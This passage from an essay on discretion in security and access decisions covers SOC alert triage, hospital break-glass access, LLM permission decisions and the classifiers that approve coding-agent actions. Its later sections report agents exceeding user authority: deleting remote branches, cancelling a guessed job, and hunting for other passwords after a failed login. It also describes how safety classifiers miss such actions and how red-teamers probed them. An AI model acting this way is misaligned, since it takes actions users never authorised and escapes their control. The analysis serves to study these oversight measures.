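The exercises involved only five people, and Stevens and colleagues do not generalise from them. The rewriting, the mentoring and the junior employee's extra practice all came before the third exercise, so nobody can tell which helped. Still, a newcomer succeeded with the detailed version, which suggests that much of what the veterans had supplied from memory was not tacit in Polanyi's sense, since their colleagues could write it down. The researchers also recommend that playbooks give the purpose of each step, so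 that staff can adapt when a step doesn't fit.

### Workarounds and front-line routines

Detailed procedures help only if people can follow them and still get their work done. For *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), Iacovos Kirlappos, Simon Parkin and Angela Sasse analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company. Earlier research had mostly sorted employees into those who comply with security policy and those who don't. The interviews revealed a third group, who cared about security but thought the official policy unworkable and devised their own alternatives. For example, staff shared passwords when getting formal access took too long.

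The researchers called these practices shadow security because security managers usually couldn't see them. They argued that companies should learn from these practices instead of just suppressing them, since a workaround shows where a policy conflicts with the work. But workarounds can still be unsafe. An employee who lends a password may know why a colleague needs a file but not that the password also opens the payroll system. An analyst who later investigates the login will also see the wrong person's name in the logs.

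Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) describes how teachers, police officers and welfare workers cope with having more cases than they can handle properly, and with cases that vary too much for fixed instructions. They develop routines, such as rationing their time or favouring the cases most likely to go well. Lipsky argued that these routines effectively become public policy, whatever the legislature intended.

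SOC analysts also have more alerts than they have time to investigate. If a team routinely closes alerts about night-time transfers after checking only the destination's reputation, that habit is its real policy on data theft, even if the playbook requires more. The comparison has limits, because Lipsky's workers met the people they were judging, who could complain about a bad decision, while an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never learn of the mistake.

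### Moving discretion into software

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how Dutch agencies had automated student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once judged cases individually. Computers then began to guide and limit their choices, and eventually the software decided most cases by itself. Front-line discretion almost disappeared, but the system designers who turned the law into code had to decide what its terms meant. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion had passed to these designers, often without the scrutiny that legislators or judges would face.

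An engineer who writes an alert exception for the nightly backup decides about every later alert that fits the condition, while an analyst who closes an alert decides only about that one. The exception should therefore get as careful a review as a policy, although it may look like a minor technical change.

This account applies less well to LLMs. A designer who tells a model to close alerts about transfers with a legitimate business purpose has not decided what counts as legitimate in each case. The model's output settles that when the alert arrives, so some discretion over how to interpret the instruction remains at the time of the decision, but no person exercises it.

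### Several analysts, one queue

Consistency is easier to measure than good judgement, because it requires only that several people decide the same cases. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, measured consistency this way in a study of alert-ranking software at an Indonesian telecoms operator. Four of the operator's analysts reviewed old alerts and marked each one for escalation, dismissal or more information. To keep the review blind, the researchers removed the software's scores and the earlier verdicts and did not tell the analysts how the alerts had been selected. They also assigned the queues at random.

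Three analysts reviewed the same 2,000 alerts, a random sample that excluded those the software ranked highest. Two other queues contained alerts that a model had ranked highly. One model was an anomaly detector, and the other had learned a triage policy from rewards. The table gives precision (the share of escalated alerts that were real threats) and recall (the share of real threats that the analyst escalated).

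| Queue | Analyst | Escalated | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unranked sample | A1 | 62.2% | 79.7% | 99.9% | −0.021 (mean) |
| | A2 | 17.2% | 13.9% | 4.8% | |
| | A4 | 24.2% | 51.3% | 25.1% | |
| Anomaly detector's choices | A2 | 6.1% | 100% | 16.1% | 0.588 |
| | A3 | 14.3% | 100% | 35.4% | |
| Reward-trained model's choices | A1 | 74.1% | 58.5% | 100% | 0.422 |
| | A3 | 43.3% | 100% | 100% | |

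Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the analysts agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each escalated at their usual rate but chose alerts at random. Kappa corrects for chance agreement because two analysts who each dismiss 90 per cent of alerts at random will still agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. On the unranked sample, the three analysts therefore agreed no more often than chance would predict.

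Ghifiardi and Rachman interpret the higher kappa of 0.588 as a sign that good ranking helps analysts agree. That is possible, but the comparison cannot establish it because the queues contained different alerts and only A2 reviewed both.

The higher figure also reflects many shared dismissals. The published rates are consistent with A3 escalating 110 alerts and A2 escalating 50 of the same ones. Across the 769 alerts on which A3 gave a valid decision, they would then have agreed on 92.2 per cent, against 81.1 per cent by chance, giving a kappa of (0.922 − 0.811) / (1 − 0.811), or about 0.59. In that case, neither analyst escalated about 200 of the queue's roughly 310 threats. On the reward-trained model's queue, kappa was lower, yet both analysts caught every threat. An organisation that trained its analysts only to agree might therefore teach them to miss the same attacks.

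The study has serious limits beyond its small sample of four analysts and one operator. The researchers describe sessions of about 45 minutes. If an analyst reviewed 2,000 alerts in one session, each alert got less than a second and a half, so the results describe rapid sorting, not investigation. The "real threats" are alerts that earlier analysts had labelled as threats, possibly wrongly. The paper is also inconsistent about the anomaly detector's queue, describing its groups of alerts as free of harmless ones but reporting that only 37.7 per cent were threats.

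### Judgement and its results

Famous cases of discretion are often used to argue for or against human judgement. In one of the best known, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty at an early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In 1999 he told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* that he had not expected a real attack to begin with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles.

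Petrov used context that the warning system lacked and correctly judged that the alarm was false. But he later told the BBC that he had never been certain and had put the odds at about even. Nobody knows what would have followed if he had reported an attack, because his superiors would have had to make further decisions before any counterattack.

On 3 July 1988, the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew had only minutes to identify the aircraft. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and identified it as a fighter. The investigation suggested that stress and the expectation of an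 attack had distorted how they read the data. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

Petrov's expectations helped him reject a false warning, while the expectations of the *Vincennes* crew led them to misread accurate data. Neither case shows how often human judgement improves on a machine's output, because people remember both for their outcomes.

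In a 2013 report, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined a programme in which airport security officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and referred some for extra screening. Officers' referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work. Differences between airports may explain some of this variation, but 21 of the 25 officers the GAO interviewed said that some of the signs were subjective. The GAO also examined reviews covering more than 400 studies, which found that people detect deception from behaviour about as well as chance, or slightly better. It judged the methods of an earlier government study too weak to support that study's conclusion that the programme was more effective than random selection.

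The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offered an explanation for such differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, but agreed that expert intuition requires reliable cues and enough practice with feedback to learn them. Airport officers had weak cues and seldom learned whether a passenger they had let through was dangerous. SOC analysts have better cues, such as a match between a transfer and an approved schedule, but they are more likely to get feedback on alerts they escalate than on those they close.

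### Local knowledge or noise?

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgements of the same problem. Variation that comes from local knowledge should appear between people who have that knowledge and those who lack it. The analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study knew about students' network tunnels, which gave them a reason to disagree with the AI agent but not with each other. When colleagues disagree about an alert, they may know different facts, weigh the risks differently or apply the same standard inconsistently.

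The differences between the telecoms analysts appear to be mostly noise. If A2 had been using knowledge that the others lacked, A2's escalations from the unranked sample should have contained more threats than a random selection. About half of the alerts in the sample were threats, but only 14 per cent of the alerts A2 escalated were threats. A4's escalations were barely better than random. A1 seems to have recognised the threats, and A1's extra escalations could reflect a reasonable preference for false positives over missed attacks. These comparisons depend on the earlier verdicts. The decisions were also very fast, and analysts with ten minutes per alert might differ much less.

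In the playbook exercises, knowledge explains more of the difference between analysts. Veterans succeeded with a playbook that left out steps and the junior employee did not, but the gap narrowed sharply after colleagues wrote down the missing steps and offered help. Some variation between analysts is therefore a sign that useful knowledge has not reached everyone.

Neither study supports a general estimate of how much variation comes from knowledge and how much is noise. An organisation could make its own estimate by giving several analysts the same past alerts, whose outcomes it has since confirmed, and asking for both verdicts and reasons. The reasons would help to separate missing knowledge from undecided priorities. It could also repeat some alerts without telling the analysts, because if an analyst answers the same alert differently with no new information, the difference is noise.

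## Access authorisation: from fixed roles to AI decisions

Most access decisions are easy, such as letting an employee open a file that the job requires. The hard requests come from legitimate users who need something the policy's writers did not expect. Hospitals get many of these requests and hold information that patients badly want to keep private, so much of the research on access comes from health care.

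Suppose Dr Berg, a heart specialist, opens the record of a surgical patient at eleven at night. The patient is not under her care. A surgeon may have just phoned to ask her about the patient's irregular heartbeat, or the patient may be her neighbour and she is curious. In both cases, the record system receives the same request from the same account and computer.

### Three ways to compute an answer

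Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs instead of people. An administrator gives each user one or more roles, such as "heart specialist" or "ward nurse", and gives each role a list of permissions. Write R(u) for the roles that user u holds and P(r) for the permissions of role r. The software lets u perform operation o on record d if

(o, d) ∈ P(r) for at least one role r in R(u).

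This takes only two lookups, so the decision is fast and easy for an auditor to check later. When Dr Berg changes jobs, the administrator changes her role instead of editing thousands of separate permissions.

The hospital has to decide how much access to give each role. If doctors may read every record, Dr Berg can help the surgeon, but she can also read about her neighbour. Restricting doctors to the records of their own department's patients prevents both. No level of access allows the first and prevents the second, because the reason for the request is not among the inputs. Finer permissions are also hard to draw up. Evered and Bogeholz (2004), in *A Case Study in Access Control Requirements for a Health Information System*, tried to work out the minimum access that each user of one small health system needed. The conditions were very complex, and the fixed access lists that such software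 generally supported could not express them clearly.

Attribute-based access control adds facts about the user, the record and the circumstances. The policy becomes a logical condition, which the software evaluates when the request arrives. One that fits Dr Berg might be:

allow if (role = doctor) AND (on duty) AND (same department as patient OR open referral to doctor's department).

The software gives Dr Berg access only if the surgeon has entered a referral, which there won't be if she is merely curious. This is the kind of detailed rule Kaplow had in mind, more sensitive to circumstances than a vague standard would be. Norway has required something similar since 2001. Hystad (2014) explains in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* that access to a patient's record there must follow from a decision about that patient's care.

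The condition fails when the surgeon phones first and does the paperwork afterwards, because the software can't check a referral made by phone and so refuses a legitimate request. The condition can also allow an illegitimate request. If the neighbour is on the heart ward under a colleague's care, Dr Berg meets the condition whenever she is on duty.

Risk-adaptive access control replaces the fixed condition with an estimate of what could go wrong. Designs differ, but a simplified version shows the idea. Let p be the probability that a request is improper, L the harm if the software allows an improper request, and C the harm if it refuses a proper one. Allowing the request costs pL on average and refusing it costs (1 − p)C, so the software should allow it when

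p < C / (C + L).

Suppose an improper look at a record does 40 units of harm and refusing a proper one does 10. The software should allow the request only if p, the probability that it is improper, is below 0.2. If the patient's heart has stopped, a wrongful refusal might do 1,000 units of harm, and the limit rises to about 0.96. The software should then allow Dr Berg's request even if it is probably improper. It can also choose a response between allowing and refusing, such as asking for a reason or notifying the privacy office.

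The estimate of p usually has to come from habits, such as which records a doctor opens and when. A doctor will therefore look suspicious when she answers an unusual call from a ward she has never worked with. The estimate will miss a nosy colleague who opens surgical records every evening, and an intruder who has talked the help desk into resetting Dr Berg's password and keeps to her usual hours. The hospital also has to choose C and L. If its managers have never decided how much privacy they would give up to avoid a delay in treatment, the engineer who sets these values will end up deciding it.

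### Breaking the glass

Hospitals deal with the remaining cases through break-glass access, which lets clinicians override the software in an emergency without prior permission. The system records each override for later review. Hystad, citing earlier work by the Norwegian researcher Lillian Røstad, notes that other safety-critical systems, such as banking and air traffic control, refuse access when in doubt, while health care allows it. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that care is too unpredictable to map onto strict rules, and that in a crisis a doctor's need for information matters more than privacy.

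Break-glass access postpones the decision on whether access is justified until after the event. That should improve the decision, because a reviewer can ask the surgeon the next morning whether he phoned. But someone has to review the exceptions, and there have to be few enough for that to be feasible.

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed access logs from a Norwegian hospital whose electronic record system relied heavily on exceptions. They found that staff used the override too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for it to count as an exception. The log was enormous, and most of the reasons in it were useless to an auditor because staff had picked a ready-made one from a list or typed something uninformative. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that nobody could feasibly check the log for misuse.

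If staff at a hospital override the software 1,000 times a day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each case, the reviews would take 83 hours a day, the work of about eleven full-time employees. The hospital could instead check a random sample of fifty a day, but if only one override in a thousand is improper, the sample would include an improper one only about once every twenty days. Dr Berg could also type "consultation" whether or not anyone had consulted her.

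Eight years later, Hystad found much the same. He questioned a panel of clinical users and a panel of system administrators over several rounds and compared their answers with reports from a hospital's record database. By then Norwegian hospitals were adopting access based on care decisions, which should have reduced the need for overrides. Staff still needed them widely to keep patients safe, and nobody systematically followed up the long logs that resulted. The two studies show that a more detailed policy did not solve the problem in Norway, but they are more than ten years old and cover only that country, so they cannot show how often hospitals elsewhere break the glass today.

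The overrides are still useful as evidence about the policy. Some of the reasons staff typed were informative, and Røstad and Edsberg used them to work out what the ordinary permissions had left out. If heart specialists override the software every night to answer calls from surgery, the hospital should probably make that access an ordinary permission, which would also leave fewer overrides and make them easier to review. Hystad's participants suggested more training, more standardised access rules and closer links between access and the steps of treatment. Kirlappos and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the shared passwords they found at a company, but break-glass access has the advantage of recording who used it.

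### Asking a language model

An LLM could in principle weigh all of this at once. It could infer from the surgeon's note that an irregular heartbeat is a matter for a heart specialist, and allow the request without a formal referral. The largest test of such judgement is *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025), which examined smartphone apps' requests for access to a user's location, contacts, photos, calendar, camera or microphone.

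The researchers recruited 307 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant wrote a short statement of their privacy preferences, then decided whether to allow a series of access requests from apps. Together they made 14,682 decisions on 111 different requests. For 84 of the requests, participants saw only the app's name and the access it requested. The other 27 came with a scenario, such as pressing a button to telephone a driver. The researchers classed six of these 27 as essential, because the user had asked for something that required the access, and six as sensitive, because the access had no apparent benefit or no connection with what the user was doing. The right answers were therefore to allow the essential requests and deny the sensitive ones. The remaining 15 were matters of preference.

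Six LLMs then decided the same requests without seeing anyone's preferences. They agreed with the majority of participants on 75 to 86 per cent of the requests. All of them allowed every essential request. Of the six sensitive requests, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 denied all, GPT-4o and a Mistral model denied five, and the Grok and DeepSeek models denied only three. Those last two accepted plausible-sounding justifications, such as the claim that a booking app needs the user's location because it is a location-based service. All of these models are now well behind the best available, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern.

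Agreement with the majority is a poor measure of correctness here, because the majority denied only four of the six sensitive requests. A model that always matched the majority would have given away data unnecessarily in the other two. Participants allowed 45 per cent of the sensitive requests overall, possibly because the apps were well known and trusted.

Majorities also hide individual differences. Without personal information, GPT-4o matched individual participants' decisions 66.5 per cent of the time. When Groschupp and colleagues gave it each person's statement, average agreement rose to 70.4 per cent. But agreement rose by as much as 55 percentage points for some people, typically those with a simple and strongly held view, and fell by as much as 33 points for others, some of whom had made decisions that contradicted their statements.

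Personalisation generally made the models more cautious. The share of decisions in which GPT-4o allowed something the participant had denied fell from 16.4 to 10.4 per cent. But on sensitive requests, the Mistral model's rate of this error doubled from 4.4 to 8.8 per cent. If a person writes that they grant every permission an app asks for, that is a real preference, but a model that follows it will sometimes hand over data for no reason.

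The researchers also showed participants some of GPT-4o's decisions with its explanations. In 611 cases the participant had originally decided differently, and in 49 per cent of these they now preferred the model's answer. They were more likely to change their minds when the model had been stricter than they were (60 per cent, if they had first allowed the request outright) than when it had been more lenient (27 per cent). Groschupp and colleagues used these changes to estimate how often the model was right. For requests without a scenario, the model and the participant agreed at first in 71.0 per cent of cases. Participants came round to the model's view in 54.9 per cent of the disagreements they reviewed, so the adjusted score is

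71.0 + 29.0 × 0.549 ≈ 86.9 per cent.

The researchers used this method to estimate that, overall, the model succeeded in 79 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the type of request and on whether they settled disagreements using feedback or the expected answers. When they used feedback, they counted every change of mind as proof that the model was right. People can also change their minds because an explanation is fluent, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish persuasion from correctness in their study. The comparison with expected answers avoids this problem, but it covers only twelve requests, and the researchers chose the answers themselves.

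A phone user's preferences also count for more than Dr Berg's. If someone is happy to share their own photos with a game, that is a strong reason to allow it. Dr Berg wants access to somebody else's information, so whether she should get it depends on the patient's wishes, the hospital's rules and the law. Even if every doctor in the country would have allowed her request, it would still be improper if nobody had phoned her. In Nissenbaum's terms, whether a flow of information is proper depends on the norms of the setting, and a poll of users is at best indirect evidence of those norms.

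Where an organisation has written down its norms, researchers can test a model against them directly. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura et al., 2025) did this by adding role permissions to two existing collections of questions about databases. A model had to write a database query if the person asking held a suitable role and refuse if not. Checking each query against the policy in a separate step reduced wrongful grants, but every system tested became less reliable as policies grew longer and more complicated. Ordinary database software enforces such permissions exactly, so there is little reason to use an LLM for that part of the decision. An LLM may be more useful for requests like the surgeon's phone call, where following the written permissions would lead to the wrong decision.

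### Deciding when to ask

A model that is usually right may be good enough if the cases it could get wrong are passed to a person. This is called deferral, and it requires a reliable measure of confidence. Groschupp and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to the word "allow" or "deny" in its answer. For GPT-4o, this probability tended to be higher on requests that participants agreed on (a correlation of 0.51). For GPT-4.1 there was no correlation, and for GPT-5 the probabilities were not available. An organisation that replaced one model with a newer one could therefore lose this safeguard without noticing.

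The researchers then let GPT-4o allow a request only at 100 per cent confidence but deny one at 50 per cent. With these limits it decided 64 per cent of requests by itself and never allowed anything that the participant had denied. But in 30 per cent of the decisions it made, it denied something that the participant had allowed. On a phone this is a nuisance, and the user can change the setting. In a hospital at night, the same limits would lock doctors out of records they needed, and the doctors would soon be using break-glass emergency access again.

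AI agents make it more important to decide when to ask users for permission, because an agent may need a dozen pieces of a user's data for one task. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tried to predict what users would permit. They had about 200 Americans imagine training a personal assistant and answer 20 questions each about sharing data with tools such as a travel-booking service or a bank. Participants could choose to share always, share this once, refuse this once or refuse always. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data the task did not need.

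Like the phone users, participants shared too much more often than they shared too little. When they mistakenly believed that a task needed certain data, they shared it about 78 per cent of the time. They were more careful with some kinds of data, such as social security numbers, which they withheld in nearly half of the cases where a task needed them.

Wu and colleagues then combined two methods of prediction. An LLM read a participant's earlier decisions, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. A second program made predictions based on the decisions of participants with similar answers, and passed its most confident ones to the LLM. The combined system predicted 85.1 per cent of decisions correctly. When the researchers accepted only predictions above a confidence threshold, accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent, but the system decided only 25.9 per cent of requests and left the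 rest to the user.

These figures are less impressive given that a program that always shared would have been right 69.3 per cent of the time, since 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test were permissions to share. Without any record of a user's earlier decisions, the system was right only 66.9 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 77.7 per cent after it had seen answers to only one to four earlier questions. With the full record, it still shared data in 15.2 per cent of the cases where the user had refused, or about 350 times.

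The test also left out the hardest cases. Wu and colleagues tried to predict only "always" and "never" answers, because these are the ones a user has asked the assistant to apply automatically. On average, participants gave such answers only about 45 per cent of the time. Otherwise they wanted the assistant to ask again, which suggests that the right answer depended on something that might change. The study therefore measures how well software can predict settled preferences, but not how well it can recognise unsettled ones, which an agent must do before it decides not to ask.

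### Software that approves other software

Developers of coding agents have already moved many of these decisions from users to classifiers. A coding agent writes programs and runs commands on its user's computer, where a single command can delete a database or publish a company's secrets. Early versions asked the user before each risky step. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, accepted 93 per cent of its prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 per cent.

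Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If 3 per cent of prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 97 per cent. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

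This is strong evidence that people approve prompts without reading them, but they are probably more careful at work. The testers were using a practice environment and had no code or customers of their own to lose. Anthropic, which designed the study, also sells the product. Its data from real use are consistent with the study's result. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. However, users chose which mode to work in, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of task.

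People seem to judge better when they are asked about a whole plan rather than a single step. Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of individual commands but 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. A plan describes a purpose, which the user knows more about than anyone else. Some users probably reject a plan because they want a different approach, for reasons unrelated to safety, but even those rejections show that they had read it.

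Anthropic's replacement for the prompts works in stages. Software rules first allow actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, where the user can reverse the change. Everything else goes to an LLM, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The LLM first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, and is instructed to block if unsure. If it blocks the action, it evaluates it again, reasoning step by step. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and prompts the user.

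OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do limited damage, and the reviewer considers only requests to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this works at OpenAI with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. After those refusals, the agent finds a safer way in four cases and asks the user in three, so the user is interrupted three times instead of 720.

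The developers' published error rates are as follows.

| Developer | Type of action | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Blocked 0.4% of harmless ones |
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Missed 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Real requests from OpenAI's agents to leave the sandbox | Refused 0.9% |
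| Trębacz and colleagues | Invented cases of agents going too far | Missed 9.7% |

The row with 52 cases is the most informative because those actions really happened, but it is also the least precise. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The companies' figures cannot be compared with each other because each company wrote its own tests. Invented cases may also be easier to recognise than real ones.

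The rates also reflect a choice about which errors to accept. The quick first check alone missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 dangerous actions and blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. Adding the slower check removed nearly all of the false blocks but let more than twice as many dangerous actions through. Anthropic evidently considered this worthwhile for a product that people buy to avoid interruptions. It advises users to review changes to important live systems themselves, and a hospital might well choose a different balance. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November 2026 the classifier was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, but that the configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still started with manual approval.

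More context improved the classifier. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and reported the ones the classifier missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public or private. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Sending code to a shared repository can be routine or a leak, depending on who can read the repository, and the command alone doesn't show who can.

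### What the agent has permission to do

An agent normally works with its user's permissions. Suppose Dr Berg tells an agent to prepare her notes for tomorrow's clinic, and the agent finds that one patient's father has the same heart condition. If her role allows her to open the father's record, the record system will accept the agent's request as a valid request from a doctor. But Dr Berg did not ask the agent to open that record, and she might have known that doing so was improper. Access control cannot establish how much of her authority she meant to give the agent.

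Anthropic's incident log contains several cases of this kind. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of some code, and the agent issued a command to delete copies on a remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user asked an agent to cancel a job. The agent did not know which job, so it picked the one with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. A third agent's login did not work, so it began to search the computer for other passwords. The users' accounts technically allowed all of these actions. Each agent was trying to finish its task, and none was under attack or pursuing a goal of its own.

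The classifier has trouble with the same question. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) has not mentioned overwriting the project's history. Similarly, approval for one deletion does not cover the next. Anthropic's engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* likewise warns that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous or the system has too little information about its environment.

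Ambiguous consent matters more because explicit consent can permit dangerous actions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the company's reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it. This is sensible, since people sometimes need to delete a database, but it means that the safety of the reviewer's decisions depends on how well it interprets a few words the user may have typed while thinking about something else.

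An outside check cannot take over this judgement completely, because it has less information than the agent. Anthropic's classifier does not receive the agent's explanations, which could sway it towards a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. If the agent proposes to cancel a job by number, the classifier therefore cannot determine whether the number came from a reliable list or a guess. It also never examines actions that the rules allow automatically. In the clinic example, opening the father's record only reads data, so a system built on the assumption that reading is harmless would allow it. OpenAI's reviewer similarly does not examine what the agent does inside the sandbox.

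So the agent itself has to recognise the limits of its authority and stop or ask when it reaches them. Capable agents do not necessarily do this well, and being better at getting round obstacles may make the problem worse. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

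Many users try to set the limits in writing. Teams can give Claude Code standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and they can also use permission rules to block particular commands, files or websites. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the two. Its automated analysis found a matching built-in control for only 16.6 per cent of the security instructions in a large collection of such files, and for 6.9 per cent of instructions about authorisation and approval. Instructions without a matching control work only if the agent follows them. Human checks suggested that even the 16.6 per cent figure was much too high. The analysis tended to count an instruction as covered if a rule could block the command it mentioned, even when the rule could not express the whole condition. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which a rule that matches file names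 does not inspect. Another instruction allowed one part of a system to read data but never to write it, which depends on what a command means rather than how it is written.

Users also weaken the rules that do work. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python", a program that can run any code. Anthropic's classifier mode ignores such broad rules while it is on.

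An organisation can rely less on the agent's judgement by giving the agent less authority. Dr Berg's agent could receive a temporary login that opens only the records of tomorrow's patients, so it could not open the father's record however it understood its task. This works when someone can list in advance what the task requires. If a patient turns out to have been treated under another name, the agent will need a record that is not on the list and will have to ask Dr Berg, who can decide whether the reason is good enough.

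## Alert triage and escalation: what analysts know and what AI agents miss

Software can ask the person who made a doubtful access request for a reason, but an alert usually arrives with nobody to ask. Most alerts are also harmless, even when the detector is very accurate, so whoever investigates one starts with the odds in favour of closing it.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 events, 10 of which are attacks. It flags 99 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. On average it produces 9.9 correct alerts and 99.9 false ones, so the share of alerts that are real is

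9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9 per cent.

More generally, let b be the share of events that are attacks (the base rate), d the share of attacks that the detector flags and f the share of harmless events that it flags. The probability that an alert is real is then

p = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this reasoning to security alerts. The fallacy is to judge an alert by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are. The paper argues that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than its detection rate does. In the example, catching every attack would raise the share of alerts that were real attacks only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about 50 per cent.

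The same arithmetic applies to whoever triages the alerts. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC, where about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. Suppose a triage system there escalated 99 per cent of real attacks and 1 per cent of harmless alerts. Out of 10,000 alerts, it would escalate about 100 harmless ones and the single real one, so about one in a hundred escalated alerts would be an attack. Most published tests contain a much higher share of attacks, so they overstate how precise a system would be in practice.

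### When an alert is worth escalating

Low precision is not a reason to ignore alerts. As *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out, acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. The sensible choice depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, L the loss if nobody stops the attack and C the cost of a review. An analyst should escalate when

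p × L > C.

Suppose a review costs 20 and p is 0.001. If the attack would cost 200,000, closing the alert loses 200 on average, so the analyst should escalate. If the attack would cost only 2,000, the average loss is 2, so the analyst should close it.

Context can change both p and L. The loss depends on what the computer holds and what relies on it, and the alert seldom includes either. Two identical alerts deserve different treatment if one concerns the server with the personnel records and the other a machine that stores old brochures.

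The effect on p can be larger still. Suppose that 9 per cent of alerts like the one about the night-time transfer from FILES-04 are real, and that 90 per cent of the harmless transfers match the backup schedule but only 1 per cent of thefts do. If the analyst finds a match in the schedule, the probability of an attack falls to about 0.1 per cent. If there is no match, it rises to about 50 per cent. For an agent that can't read the schedule, the estimate stays at 9 per cent however well it reasons about everything else. If the possible loss is 2,000, the agent has to escalate alerts that it could have closed after a single lookup. If the possible loss is 200,000, even a match does not justify closing the alert, and the analyst needs further evidence, such as confirmation that the destination account belongs to the company.

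The formula assumes that a reviewer will recognise the attack in time to prevent the loss. If reviewers recognise only half of real attacks, escalation is worth half as much. C also rises during a busy shift, because reviewing one alert delays another that may be real. Someone also has to choose L, and Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend that a SOC's leaders set the costs of missed attacks and wasted reviews explicitly and update them every quarter. When a missed attack costs far more than a wasted hour, they advise sending analysts more alerts and accepting lower precision.

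### What analysts kept and what they changed

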